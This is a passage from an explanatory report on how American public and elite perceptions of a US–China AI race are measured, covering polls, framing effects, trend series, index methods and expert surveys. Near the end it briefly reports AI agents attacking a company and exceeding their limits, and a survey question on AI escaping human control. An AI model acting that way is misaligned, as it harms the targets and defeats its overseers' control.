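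Replacing Japan with China would add 3.5 points for AI and 3.0 for cars. Replacing cars with AI would add 1.0 point for China and 0.5 for Japan. Most of the 7.5 would then reflect feelings about China, and only the half-point difference between the two AI effects would reflect fear of Chinese AI in particular.

### What Americans would trade for a lead

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults conducted on September 16–18, 2026. Most thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted AI development to slow down. These views would be compatible if people wanted both countries to slow down with the United States still ahead. Since the questions were separate, people may also have agreed with both statements because each sounded appealing, without comparing them.

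The AP-NORC poll, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has the same limitation. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Respondents also rated how important several aims should be for the government. According to the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the lowest of the six aims in the report.

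Americans rate competition with China well below jobs and control of the technology as a government priority, though Republicans give it more weight than Democrats do. A low rating does not necessarily mean that people have little fear of China's AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the AP interviewed, objected to the argument that Americans must do something because China is doing it, but a person can hold that view and still think China's AI is dangerous.

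Three other pollsters have made registered voters choose: Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Napolitan News (2026); and Change Research, in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

| Poll | Voters | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
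| Napolitan News, March 9–10, 2026 | 1,000 | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead, or limited regulation | 33% to 43%, with 23% not sure |
| Swartz, April 3–7, 2026 | 2,702 | Stricter regulation that might give up the lead to China, or less strict rules | A majority for stricter regulation |

Voters chose the cautious option by four to one in December but rejected it by ten points in March. Margins of error of about three points cannot explain the difference, and so many voters are unlikely to have changed their minds in three months. The two questions framed the choice differently. In the Fox question, the cautious option came with a benefit, managing risks to the country, and no drawback. In Napolitan's question, strict regulation came with a drawback, China taking the lead, and limited regulation came with none.

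Most voters in the Change Research poll chose strict rules despite the stated downside, so mentioning China does not by itself determine the result. Napolitan's "not sure" option may explain the difference between the two polls. Support for regulation in the Napolitan poll would rise to as much as 56 per cent if nearly all of the 23 per cent who were unsure leaned that way when pressed, but only to 43 per cent if they divided like the other respondents. Neither poll shows how they would divide, and a news report that left them out would hide this uncertainty.

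For Politico's poll, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between September 13 and 15, 2026, shortly after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that the technology could kill everyone. Goddard (2026) quotes the results in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Politico found that 63 per cent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the 63 per cent included 37 per cent who thought destruction almost certain (17 per cent) or saw a significant risk (20 per cent), and 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk.

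The Blaze reports that 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent didn't know. Support was 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right. Answers depend on how much people fear AI itself as well as how much they fear China. Someone who fears both might support or oppose a pause, so a rise in support would not be evidence that the perceived threat from China had fallen.

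### Experiments on framing

A more direct way to study the language of an arms race is to vary it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an early attempt, which was part of a survey of American attitudes. The survey had 2,000 respondents, according to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains that everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" and that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to groups, and those in the treatment groups read one of three short news articles about the race, one of which took a nationalist line.

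They concluded that anyone who wants to convey the dangers of a US–China arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. The design suited comparing arguments. It is less useful for measuring how the phrase "arms race" affects people, because even respondents who read no article had just been told that, according to "leading analysts", a race was under way. Any fear that statement aroused would be present in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

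Later pollsters have mostly asked for an opinion both with and without mentioning a rival. In the Gallup survey, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. America's New Majority Project, a political group, asked people twice whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 per cent said yes, which the group reports as an increase of 14 per cent. If it means percentage points, support was 19 per cent at first and rose by the same amount as in the Gallup survey.

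These shifts suggest that a rival's progress sways a sizeable minority but not most people. However, anyone who is asked the same question again right after a warning about China can guess how the pollster expects their answer to change. Randomly assigning each person to see only one version of the question avoids this problem.

A cleaner way to test the effect of arms race language would be to ask half of a sample a question about "the AI arms race with China" and the other half the same question about "AI development in China", with no introduction to either. In a poll of 2,000 people, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an effect of 14 points but not one of 3, so a pollster who expected a small effect would need several times as many respondents.

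## Making a time series from polls

To show that opinion has changed, a pollster needs a trend question, which is asked in the same words of comparable samples at several dates. Single polls from different organisations are a poor substitute. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) found that in November 2025, 30 per cent of Americans thought the United States had superiority over China in AI and 29 per cent thought China had it. Seven months later, the Pew Research Center's figures were 12 per cent for the United States and 36 per cent for China. Opinion might not have changed at all between the two polls, although plotting them together would suggest that American confidence had collapsed. A third of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while only 8 per cent of the Institute's said they didn't know, and the Institute's "superiority" may mean something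 different from Pew's "more advanced".

Polls on the war with Iran show how large such false changes can be. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) compares two surveys from early November 2026. In the Reagan survey, 45 per cent approved of American "military actions" against Iran, while in the other, 26 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of Iran. Approval in the Reagan survey had fallen 9 points from 54 per cent in June. Comparing its June figure with the other survey's November figure would give a fall of 28 points.

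### Changes of method within one survey

Even a single organisation's series can contain breaks. The Reagan Institute's pollsters used to ask whether Americans would support committing "ground troops" to defend Taiwan. In 2025 they asked about "forces" instead, and support rose from 48 to 60 per cent. *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine, NATO* (2025) presents this as a rise in support and does not mention the new wording. Most of the rise is probably real, but readers can tell this only because the pollsters also asked about five other ways of helping Taiwan in the same words both years, and support for those rose by 6 to 15 points.

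Question order can have a similar effect. In the 2025 survey, 27 per cent thought that putting more AI into military systems was a good idea. That rose to 38 per cent after respondents read that experts thought it would give a strategic advantage over China. If a later survey mentioned this advantage before asking the plain question, support might jump even though nobody's general view had changed.

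A change in interview method can also affect the results. Fox News (2025) notes that its surveys before January 2024 were by telephone only, and that the wording online may differ slightly. In the Reagan series, the share of respondents who could not say whether a country was an ally or an enemy rose between October 2019 and February 2021 from 2 to 10 per cent for Britain, from 3 to 14 per cent for Japan and from 2 to 13 per cent for Mexico. Americans are unlikely to have become unsure about so many countries at once. A more likely cause is a change in how people took the survey, such as a visible "don't know" button online.

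Excluding these answers makes the trend for China steeper. Over the same period, the share of all respondents who called China an enemy rose from 60 to 67 per cent. Among those who gave an opinion, it rose from 62.5 to 76 per cent, almost twice the increase.

### Which AI questions pollsters have repeated

The best American source of repeated questions is the Reagan Institute's *Reagan National Defense Survey*, which began in 2018. Several of its questions about AI have comparable results from at least two rounds of the survey.

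| Share who say that | Feb 2021 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US is the best in the world at AI | 17% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| The US has superiority over China in AI | not asked | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| China has superiority over the US in AI | not asked | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| More AI in US military systems is a good idea | not asked | 20% | not asked | 27% |

Three of these four questions are about who leads and the fourth is about a policy, so none of them measures fear. Confidence in American AI clearly rose between 2023 and 2024, but so did confidence in other American strengths. For example, the share who thought the United States had economic superiority over China rose from 34 to 41 per cent. Part of the rise in the AI figures may therefore come from a generally more confident mood.

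The Institute's summer survey comes closer to measuring perceived threat. In June 2025, 78 per cent of respondents were extremely or somewhat concerned about China developing AI more advanced than America's. In June 2026 the figure was 75 per cent, according to the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). Only these two readings are comparable, so they cannot be combined with the 82 per cent from May 2024 to show a steady decline. The 2024 question asked about concern over "Chinese development of artificial intelligence capabilities" and did not mention China getting ahead.

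The fall from 78 to 75 per cent is also not specific to AI. Concern about China becoming the biggest economy fell by 4 points and concern about its human rights violations by 5. The share who thought that keeping nuclear weapons from Iran mattered to the United States fell by 8 points, and the share who thought that Israel's security mattered fell by 6. Americans may have lost some interest in foreign affairs, or the mix of people surveyed may have changed slightly. *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026) reports 151 interviews by text-message link, a method that the Reagan Institute (2025) does not list for the previous summer. However, some or all of those interviews may belong to an extra sample of young Trump supporters that the main figures exclude.

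Gallup and SCSP surveyed Americans about AI in 2025 and 2026, so they could also build a series. Gallup's summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), reports that the share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 per cent in a year, while trust in AI stayed low and optimism about its effect on the economy, productivity and jobs declined. The summary gives no new figure for the 2025 question about AI attacks by foreign governments.

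### China as a stand-in for Chinese AI

Much longer series exist on China in general. The Reagan survey has asked people about every year since 2018 to name, in their own words, the country they see as the greatest threat. The 2026 figures come from The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

| Greatest threat | Nov 2018 | Oct 2019 | Feb 2021 | Nov 2021 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
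|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 21% | 28% | 37% | 52% | 43% | 51% | 49% | 48% | 36% |
| Russia | 30% | 25% | 16% | 14% | 31% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Iran | 7% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 3% | 13% |

This question ranks countries against one another, so China's share can fall because another country has become more frightening. That happened in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. China's share dropped by 9 points, even though the share who called China an enemy on a separate question rose from 65 to 75 per cent. The 12-point drop in 2026 may partly reflect fear of Iran, since it came in a year of war with that country.

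The enemy question doesn't have this problem, but its trend depends on which answers an analyst counts. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who called China any kind of enemy hardly changed (77 to 76 per cent), while the share who called it a strong enemy fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, has an even longer series. The Council asks Americans whether the development of China as a world power is a critical threat to the United States, an important but not critical threat, or not an important threat. In 2025, 50 per cent called it critical. *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026) breaks the series down by generation.

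| Generation | Born | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 42% | 70% | 62% |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 36% | 62% | 56% |

Younger people are much less worried. Among Millennials, born from 1981 to 1996, the share rose from 33 per cent in 2020 to 48 per cent and then fell to 43 per cent in 2025. In Generation Z it fell from 50 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent in 2025. The 50 per cent figure is odd because Jin and Kafura also describe Generation Z as the least concerned throughout. It may come from a survey taken later in 2020 than the other generations' figures, after the pandemic had begun. The group's membership also changed, since many of its adults in 2025 were children in 2020.

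Republicans have usually been more likely than Democrats to call China's rise a critical threat, but that does not always make them more cautious about technology. In June 2026, Shaw and colleagues found that 61 per cent of Republicans and 39 per cent of Democrats would support a trade deal that eased restrictions on selling China technology with possible military uses. Trump's government would make the deal, so trust in him probably affected the answers as much as fear of China did.

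These series are only a proxy for perceived threat from Chinese AI. The largest rise in the Chicago series followed the pandemic, which had nothing to do with AI. Concern then fell in every generation between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the alarm over DeepSeek. If Americans became more afraid of Chinese AI in those years, other feelings about China outweighed that fear. Most people also seem to have an economic threat in mind. More than half of every generation except Generation Z told the Council that China's economic power was a greater threat than its military power, and even in Generation Z economic power was the most common answer. A question on China is still useful as a comparison, because if concern about Chinese AI rises while concern about China stays level, the increase is more likely to be about AI.

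### How large a change must be

Two polls will usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because each reaches different people. For two simple random samples, a change exceeds this sampling error at the usual 95 per cent level if it is larger than

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer in each poll and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. With 1,000 people in each poll and shares near 50 per cent, the result is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. This is more than the margin of 3.1 points for either poll alone, because both polls contain error. The threshold is 3.8 points for shares near 75 per cent and 2.6 points for shares near 90 per cent.

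By this test, the fall in concern about Chinese AI from 78 to 75 per cent could be sampling error. Only half of the 1,254 respondents in 2026 were asked the question, so the threshold would be about 4.1 points even if all 1,257 respondents in 2025 had been asked it. The fall in the share naming China as the greatest threat, from 48 to 36 per cent, far exceeds the threshold of 2.7 points for two samples of about 2,500.

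A real change in opinion has to be larger than the threshold for pollsters to detect it reliably. If opinion really moved by 4.4 points, the threshold for two polls of 1,000, the polls would show a significant difference only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured change smaller as larger. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the real change would have to be about 6.3 points. The threshold is much higher for small groups, reaching 8.8 points with 250 young adults in each poll. To make a change of 2 points significant, each poll would need about 4,800 people.

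Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually increases the error. The Chicago Council's adjustment is tiny, but a poll with heavier weighting might have a design effect of 1.5, meaning its variance is 1.5 times that of a simple random sample. The threshold would then be 5.4 points instead of 4.4. The formula also assumes random selection. *National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025) interviewed 984 randomly selected people by telephone and 1,523 people online who were not randomly selected. It used the telephone sample to adjust the online one, but no formula for random samples fully covers the error that remains.

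A longer series makes gradual changes easier to see. Suppose five yearly polls of 1,000 people each give 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 per cent. The total rise of 8 points is statistically significant, even though no single yearly change is.

### Stimson's dyad ratios

Few poll questions on AI have been asked even five times, so an analyst may want to combine different questions. The political scientist James Stimson devised a way to do this for his measure of "policy mood", which tracks whether Americans want more or less from their government. Pollsters had asked hundreds of relevant questions over the decades, but most only in some years. Stimson's method, the dyad ratios algorithm, ignores differences in level between questions and uses only how answers to each question change over time.

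A dyad is a pair of readings of the same question. The ratio between them provides an estimate of how far the index should move:

index in year t = index in year s × (share in year t ÷ share in year s)

Two invented questions show the calculation. Question A is whether people worry that China will overtake the United States in AI. Question B is whether they think China is likely to use AI in an attack.

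| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 50% | 55% | not asked |
| Question B | not asked | 80% | 72% |
| Index | 100 | 110 | 99 |

The index starts at 100 in 2024. It rises to 100 × 55/50 = 110 in 2025, using question A, and falls to 110 × 72/80 = 99 in 2026, using question B. Perceived threat therefore ends about where it began. Plotting the raw figures, 50 per cent for 2024 and 72 per cent for 2026, would instead show a steep rise, but only because more people agree with question B than with question A.

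When several dyads end in the same year, the method averages their estimates. Suppose pollsters had also asked question A in 2026 and found 60 per cent. Its 2024 reading would give 100 × 60/50 = 120, its 2025 reading would give 110 × 60/55 = 120, and question B would still give 99. The unweighted average of these three estimates is 113. Stimson's full procedure works through the years in both directions and combines the results. It also gives more weight to questions that move with the common series, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

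Errors build up along the chain. If each of the four polls in the table had 1,000 respondents, the value of 99 for 2026 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to tell a modest rise since 2024 from a modest fall.

Ratios also depend on which answer the analyst counts. In question B, the share who think an attack is likely falls by a tenth, from 80 to 72 per cent, while the share who don't think so rises by two-fifths, from 20 to 28 per cent. An index of calm would therefore move much more than the index of fear. An analyst should decide beforehand which answer to count, and check whether the other leads to a similar conclusion.

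### Does one attitude lie behind the answers?

The method's main assumption is that all the questions reflect one underlying attitude. If they do, a change in the answers to any of them is evidence of a change in that attitude. This is plausible for policy mood, since people who want more spending on schools often want more on health care too. But answers about AI mix hope with fear, and the two need not move in opposite directions.

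As a small test, suppose an analyst uses the Reagan figures to build an index of perceived threat from three questions that the pollsters asked in both November 2023 and November 2025, with 2023 set at 100.

| Answer taken as a sign of fear | 2023 | 2025 | Index for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has superiority in AI | 29% | 29% | 100 |
| The US is not among the best at AI | 20% | 18% | 90 |
| More AI in the US military is a good idea | 20% | 27% | 135 |
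| Average | | | 108 |

The index rises by 8 per cent, entirely because of the question on military AI. Treating support for military AI as a sign of fear is defensible, since support rises when people hear about an advantage over China. But support may also come from enthusiasm for the technology, in which case the fearful people are those who call it a bad idea. Using their share, which fell from 27 to 24 per cent, gives 89 for the question and an average of 93, so the same survey can show perceived threat rising by 8 per cent or falling by 7.

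Stimson's weights would normally identify a question that does not belong, because its movements would not match the others', but two readings are too few for this. With two readings, any two questions that change have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, and the correlation is undefined for a question that does not change, such as the one about Chinese superiority. Even with more readings, correlation would not show what the questions have in common. For example, the decline in economic optimism that Gallup found could run parallel to rising fear of China for several years, even though it reflects worry about jobs and productivity.

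A separate index for each kind of belief would be safer, but there is very little data for an index of fear of harm from another state. The Reagan question about more advanced Chinese AI gives only one pair of readings, from June 2025 and June 2026. Gallup's question about an attack, asked in 2025, would give another pair if it were repeated in the same words.

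## Surveys of experts and officials, and the record of official speech

Pollsters have repeated few of their questions about AI, and surveys of elites are even rarer. Two American think tanks have recently surveyed people who make or advise on security policy. One asked about AI, with few questions on China, while the other's survey was about China and its published results include nothing on AI. Official texts cover a much longer period, but they record only what officials chose to say in public.

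### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the questionnaire, for which IST offered $150. Of these, 87 per cent serve or have served in the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals.

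The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. In October 2025 a statement on its website called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey's subject and sponsor may both have attracted people who were already worried about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

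Few of the more than 70 questions name another state. These come closest to the subject of an arms race:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the US and China? | Increase it 54%, reduce it 7%, uncertain 27% |
| What are the three greatest threats from AI to US national security? | 72% included misuse by adversaries |
| How will AI change conflict? | New great-power conflict 23%, more regional conflicts 19%, no significant change 15%, unsure 32% |
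| How concerned are you that AI in nuclear command systems will intensify an arms race? (42 people) | At least moderately 72% |

None of these questions isolates fear of another state. "Adversaries" could include terrorists, and either country's AI could cause an escalation. When respondents ranked the risks of military AI, they put the erosion of American superiority by an adversary's systems third. They were more worried about decisions moving too fast for human commanders and about weapons that kill without human authorisation.

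In the open answers on nuclear weapons, respondents most feared accidental use, for instance after a false warning from an AI system. Singer's formula does not account for this fear, since a rival with no hostile intent scores zero even if its faulty warning system could start a war. A survey limited to capability and intent would therefore miss some of the danger that specialists see in an arms race.

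### AI leadership against the risk of catastrophe

IST's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) opens with the finding that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The finding combines answers to two questions. The first was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The second was how high a risk of such a catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Respondents chose from ranges of probability.

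Only 56 of the 111 gave a concrete answer to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. The first two groups together make up 61 per cent of the 56 but only 31 per cent of the whole sample. The nine in the same range may not have exceeded their limit, since someone who estimates the risk at 2 per cent and would accept 4 could choose "one to under five per cent" both times. The 25 who were clearly above their limit are 45 per cent of the 56, so they are not a majority even of that group.

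The question about acceptable risk is still promising, because it could show how much risk people would take to avoid falling behind. About 35 per cent of respondents would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, 12 per cent would accept 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to give a limit. But a person might accept a high risk for economic growth rather than from fear of China. A future survey could ask for the limit twice, first if China would otherwise lead and then if an American ally would. The difference between the two answers would measure how much extra risk people would take to keep China from leading.

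The press release also states that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. But in the survey, each respondent gave a probability, and 33 per cent was the median. Anyone assembling a series from press releases could compare a share of respondents in one year with a median probability in another.

### The CSIS survey of China experts

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former officials and China specialists from December 1 to 18, 2025. Most had worked in the field for over 20 years and knew Mandarin. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to 17 questions about the general relationship, trade, diplomacy and military affairs. None of the reported results concerns AI, even though the respondents' fields included technology.

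On the wider rivalry, about half of the respondents thought that China saw the United States as a "strategic competitor", and almost as many chose "adversary". A third expected relations to become more antagonistic in 2026, a third expected more cooperation and a third expected little change.

In several questions, Lin and colleagues asked respondents to judge change over time themselves. They do not compare these results with an earlier round. For example, 41 per cent thought the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, 24 per cent thought it was lower and 35 per cent saw no change. The net balance (higher minus lower) is +17 points.

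A net balance gives some evidence of change from a single survey, but it shows the direction of the change and not its size. It would be the same whether 41 per cent thought the risk had doubled or barely risen. Respondents may also misremember what they believed a year ago. In a random sample of 79, this balance would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true figure could be close to zero.

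Retrospective answers also become outdated quickly. Sinica Podcast's *The Fever Broken — for Now*, a talk from September 2026, describes an improvement in the American mood towards China since about October 2025. Yet in December 2025, 57 per cent of the CSIS experts disagreed that relations were more stable than a year before. One commentator's impression is weak evidence against 79 experts, but only asking them the same questions again could show whether they have since come to agree with him or her.

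### What a small panel can show over time

Tkeshelashvili has described the first results of IST's AI Risk Barometer as a baseline. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists policymakers' appetite for risk among the things the project set out to study. A second round would be welcome, but only a large change between rounds would exceed sampling error. By the formula for comparing two polls, the share who expect AI to increase the risk of escalation with China would have to rise from 54 per cent to about 67 per cent. For the finding based on 56 people, the change would have to be about 18 points.

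The formula assumes random samples, and neither think tank drew one. If the next panel has a different mix of experts, the result can change even though nobody's opinion has. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) expected security specialists to find China more threatening than East Asia specialists do, because security specialists tend to think in terms of great-power competition and past European wars. If 70 per cent of security specialists and 40 per cent of East Asia specialists expected harm from China's AI in both of two rounds, the overall percentage would still rise if security specialists made up more of the second panel.

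| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists on the panel | 60 | 40 |
| Regional specialists on the panel | 40 | 60 |
| Share of the panel expecting harm | 58% | 52% |

Giving each profession half the weight in both rounds would produce 55 per cent each time and remove the false six-point fall in perceived threat. Weighting works only for characteristics that the researchers record, so it cannot correct for a second panel whose members accepted the invitation because a recent incident had frightened them.

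Surveying the same people again is a better solution, and it also lets a small panel detect smaller changes. In a panel of 50 experts, for example, 20 might at first be worried about China's AI. If a year later ten others have become worried and two have stopped worrying, the share rises from 40 to 56 per cent. Had those figures come from two separate random samples of 50, the difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points and could easily be chance. With the same 50 people, only the 12 who changed their minds contribute to the uncertainty, so the margin falls to about 13 points and the 16-point rise exceeds it. Experts who retire or decline to answer again would gradually weaken the comparison, but researchers can check whether those who left had been more worried than those who stayed.

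Timing would complicate even this design. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that IST launched its survey just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared and closed it before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. A rise in alarm by 2027 could reflect those incidents, in which AI systems exceeded their limits, and have little to do with China. A second round would need separate questions about the danger from AI systems and the danger from China.

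Lin and Ralston ran a much larger elite survey in December 2022, questioning 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 who had held fairly senior policy posts under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump. They also put parallel questions to 1,931 members of the public. Both groups rated the threat that China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects around the world, posed to American interests. Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence for the consensus on China that many writers take for granted. They also showed some respondents a Chinese reassurance, such as a statement about debt relief for African countries, and compared their reactions with those of a control group. Repeating this experiment with a Chinese promise about military AI could show how far experts' estimates of China's intent depend on what China says.

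### How presidents and others speak of China

Researchers can study official speech without recruiting anyone, because archives hold the words of officials who would never fill in a questionnaire. Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026), in *The China Backlash*, analyse presidential and congressional records, newspapers, social media and think tank reports. They measure how often each source covers China, which indicates salience, and how positively or negatively it presents the country, which comes closer to measuring an attitude.

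A simple measure of tone subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and divides by the length of the text. A 200-word passage on China with 6 positive words and 10 negative ones would score (6 − 10) ÷ 200, or −2 per cent. This score is a poor measure of perceived threat, especially for AI. A senator who warns that China has made brilliant progress and built world-leading AI uses mostly favourable words to describe something he fears. Criticism of China's treatment of dissidents is negative but doesn't imply that China will harm the United States.

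In presidential documents, the tone towards China has become steadily less favourable since the early 2000s, well before Donald Trump took office. The other sources were already negative in earlier decades. Geyiktepe and Rodrik conclude that presidents moved towards a view that Congress, the press and think tanks had long expressed, and that attitudes did not worsen across the board. Averaging all the sources would hide this difference. For example, if the score for presidents fell from +10 to −10 while the score for Congress stayed at −10, the average would fall from 0 to −10, wrongly suggesting that Washington as a whole had turned against China.

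### From the bottom up or from the specialists down

Geyiktepe and Rodrik find no evidence that presidents set the tone for the country. Both their long-run and their shorter-term evidence suggests that ideas about China spread from the bottom up. This finding and the Georgetown suggestion that specialist foreign policy writing encouraged the wider public to see a competition over AI can both be true, because Geyiktepe and Rodrik include Congress and think tanks in the "bottom". An idea that moved from a think tank report to the newspapers and then into a presidential speech would fit both accounts, since it would have spread up to the president and down from specialists to the public.

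The two studies also differ in subject, since one measures tone towards China over many decades and the other counts references to an AI race from 2012 to 2020. Presidents may have followed public opinion on China as a whole while a small group of specialists introduced the rest of the country to the idea of an AI race. AI is a technical subject, so specialists are more likely to have led opinion on it than on, for example, lost factory jobs.

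Evidence on trade supports the bottom-up account for China in general. Arezki, Le and colleagues (2026) find in *Import competition and U.S. sentiment toward China* that sentiment toward China worsened more in American communities that faced more competition from Chinese imports. The effect extended to political, military and national security matters. Some of the apparent fear of China's military power may therefore have begun with trade competition.

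Arezki and colleagues' news-based index peaked in 2007 and turned negative only afterward, whereas Geyiktepe and Rodrik find negative news coverage even before 2000. The results may differ because the studies used different newspapers or scoring methods. Where a tone scale sets zero depends on the method, so whether coverage was becoming more negative is more informative than whether it was "negative" in a particular year.

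The order of events also leaves it uncertain who influenced whom. If Congress and the press had been critical of China for decades, their criticism alone cannot explain why presidents changed in the 2000s rather than the 1990s. China's growth, or its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, might have changed presidents' minds directly. To show diffusion, a study would need to find that changes in one source repeatedly came before similar changes in another, after accounting for events that influenced both.

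"Bottom-up" also doesn't have to mean that voters lead. A Washington think tank analyst writing in the Taipei Times (2026) describes a widening gap between a hawkish elite and a more cautious public. If the analyst is right, a series based on official speech would now overstate how threatened ordinary Americans feel.

### Counting AI and China together

Nobody appears to have published a series that counts mentions of AI and China together in congressional speeches, hearings or strategy documents. The State of the Union addresses and hostile bills used to check the US–China Tension index concern China in general. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Chivvis and Miller (2023), also concerns China in general. It combines a count of bills on China with a reading of the Congressional Record, members' speeches and articles, and informal interviews with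 staff. The combination is sensible because a bill count measures activity and the reading shows what members are worried about.

A researcher could build the missing series from the Congressional Record, but would first have to decide whether to count speeches or the members who give them. Suppose 20 members of Congress give 40 speeches warning about China's AI one year, and 15 members give 90 the next. The number of speeches has more than doubled, but the number of members giving them has fallen by a quarter. The number of members better measures how widely Congress shares the fear, while the number of speeches measures how much floor time the subject takes up.

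Changes in party strength could also move the count. Schwerha (2022), in *Are US leaders tough on China?*, cites a study by John Kuk, Deborah Seligsohn and Jiakun Jack Zhang which found that Republicans in Congress use stronger language against China than Democrats do. A shift of a few seats should have little effect, however. If every Republican in the House gave two warnings a year and every Democrat one, a change from 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats to 200 and 235 would reduce the total from 655 to 635, or by 3 per cent. A count of hearings is more sensitive to a change of majority, because the majority party chairs the committees and largely decides their subjects and witnesses. A new majority could halve the number of hearings on Chinese AI even if members feared it as much as before.

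Strategy documents are too infrequent for a monthly or even a yearly index, and a word count can miss their most telling passages. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 National Security Strategy lists the Western Hemisphere first among the regions. That order indicates a priority, however often the text mentions China. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a sentence in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This clearly expresses the attitude behind an arms race, but it doesn't name a rival, so a search for "AI" near "China" would miss it.

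### Officials with reasons to exaggerate

Officials who describe a threat often want something, such as money, votes or a law. The US Innovation and Competition Act of 2021, for example, authorised $110 billion for technological research to help the country compete with China. According to E-International Relations' *Explaining Bipartisan Support for the US Innovation and Competition Act* (2021), the Senate added loosely related spending to the bill, and Republicans used the negotiations to blame earlier Democratic administrations for China's rise. A count of threat language would have risen during this debate partly for budgetary and partisan reasons. The essay nevertheless concludes that both parties sincerely opposed China's authoritarianism, so a member with something to gain from the bill could also have believed in the threat.

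The argument has since spread to disputes in which China has little part. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) reports that allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for including two Chinese scholars in a panel on the dangers of AI. Others suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Capelouto that it was far-fetched to see China as a serious cause of that opposition. Samm Sacks, who studies technology relations between the two countries, warned that calling everything a Chinese security issue makes the term meaningless. Doing so would also inflate an index of perceived threat, because disputes about electricity prices would be counted as fear of China.

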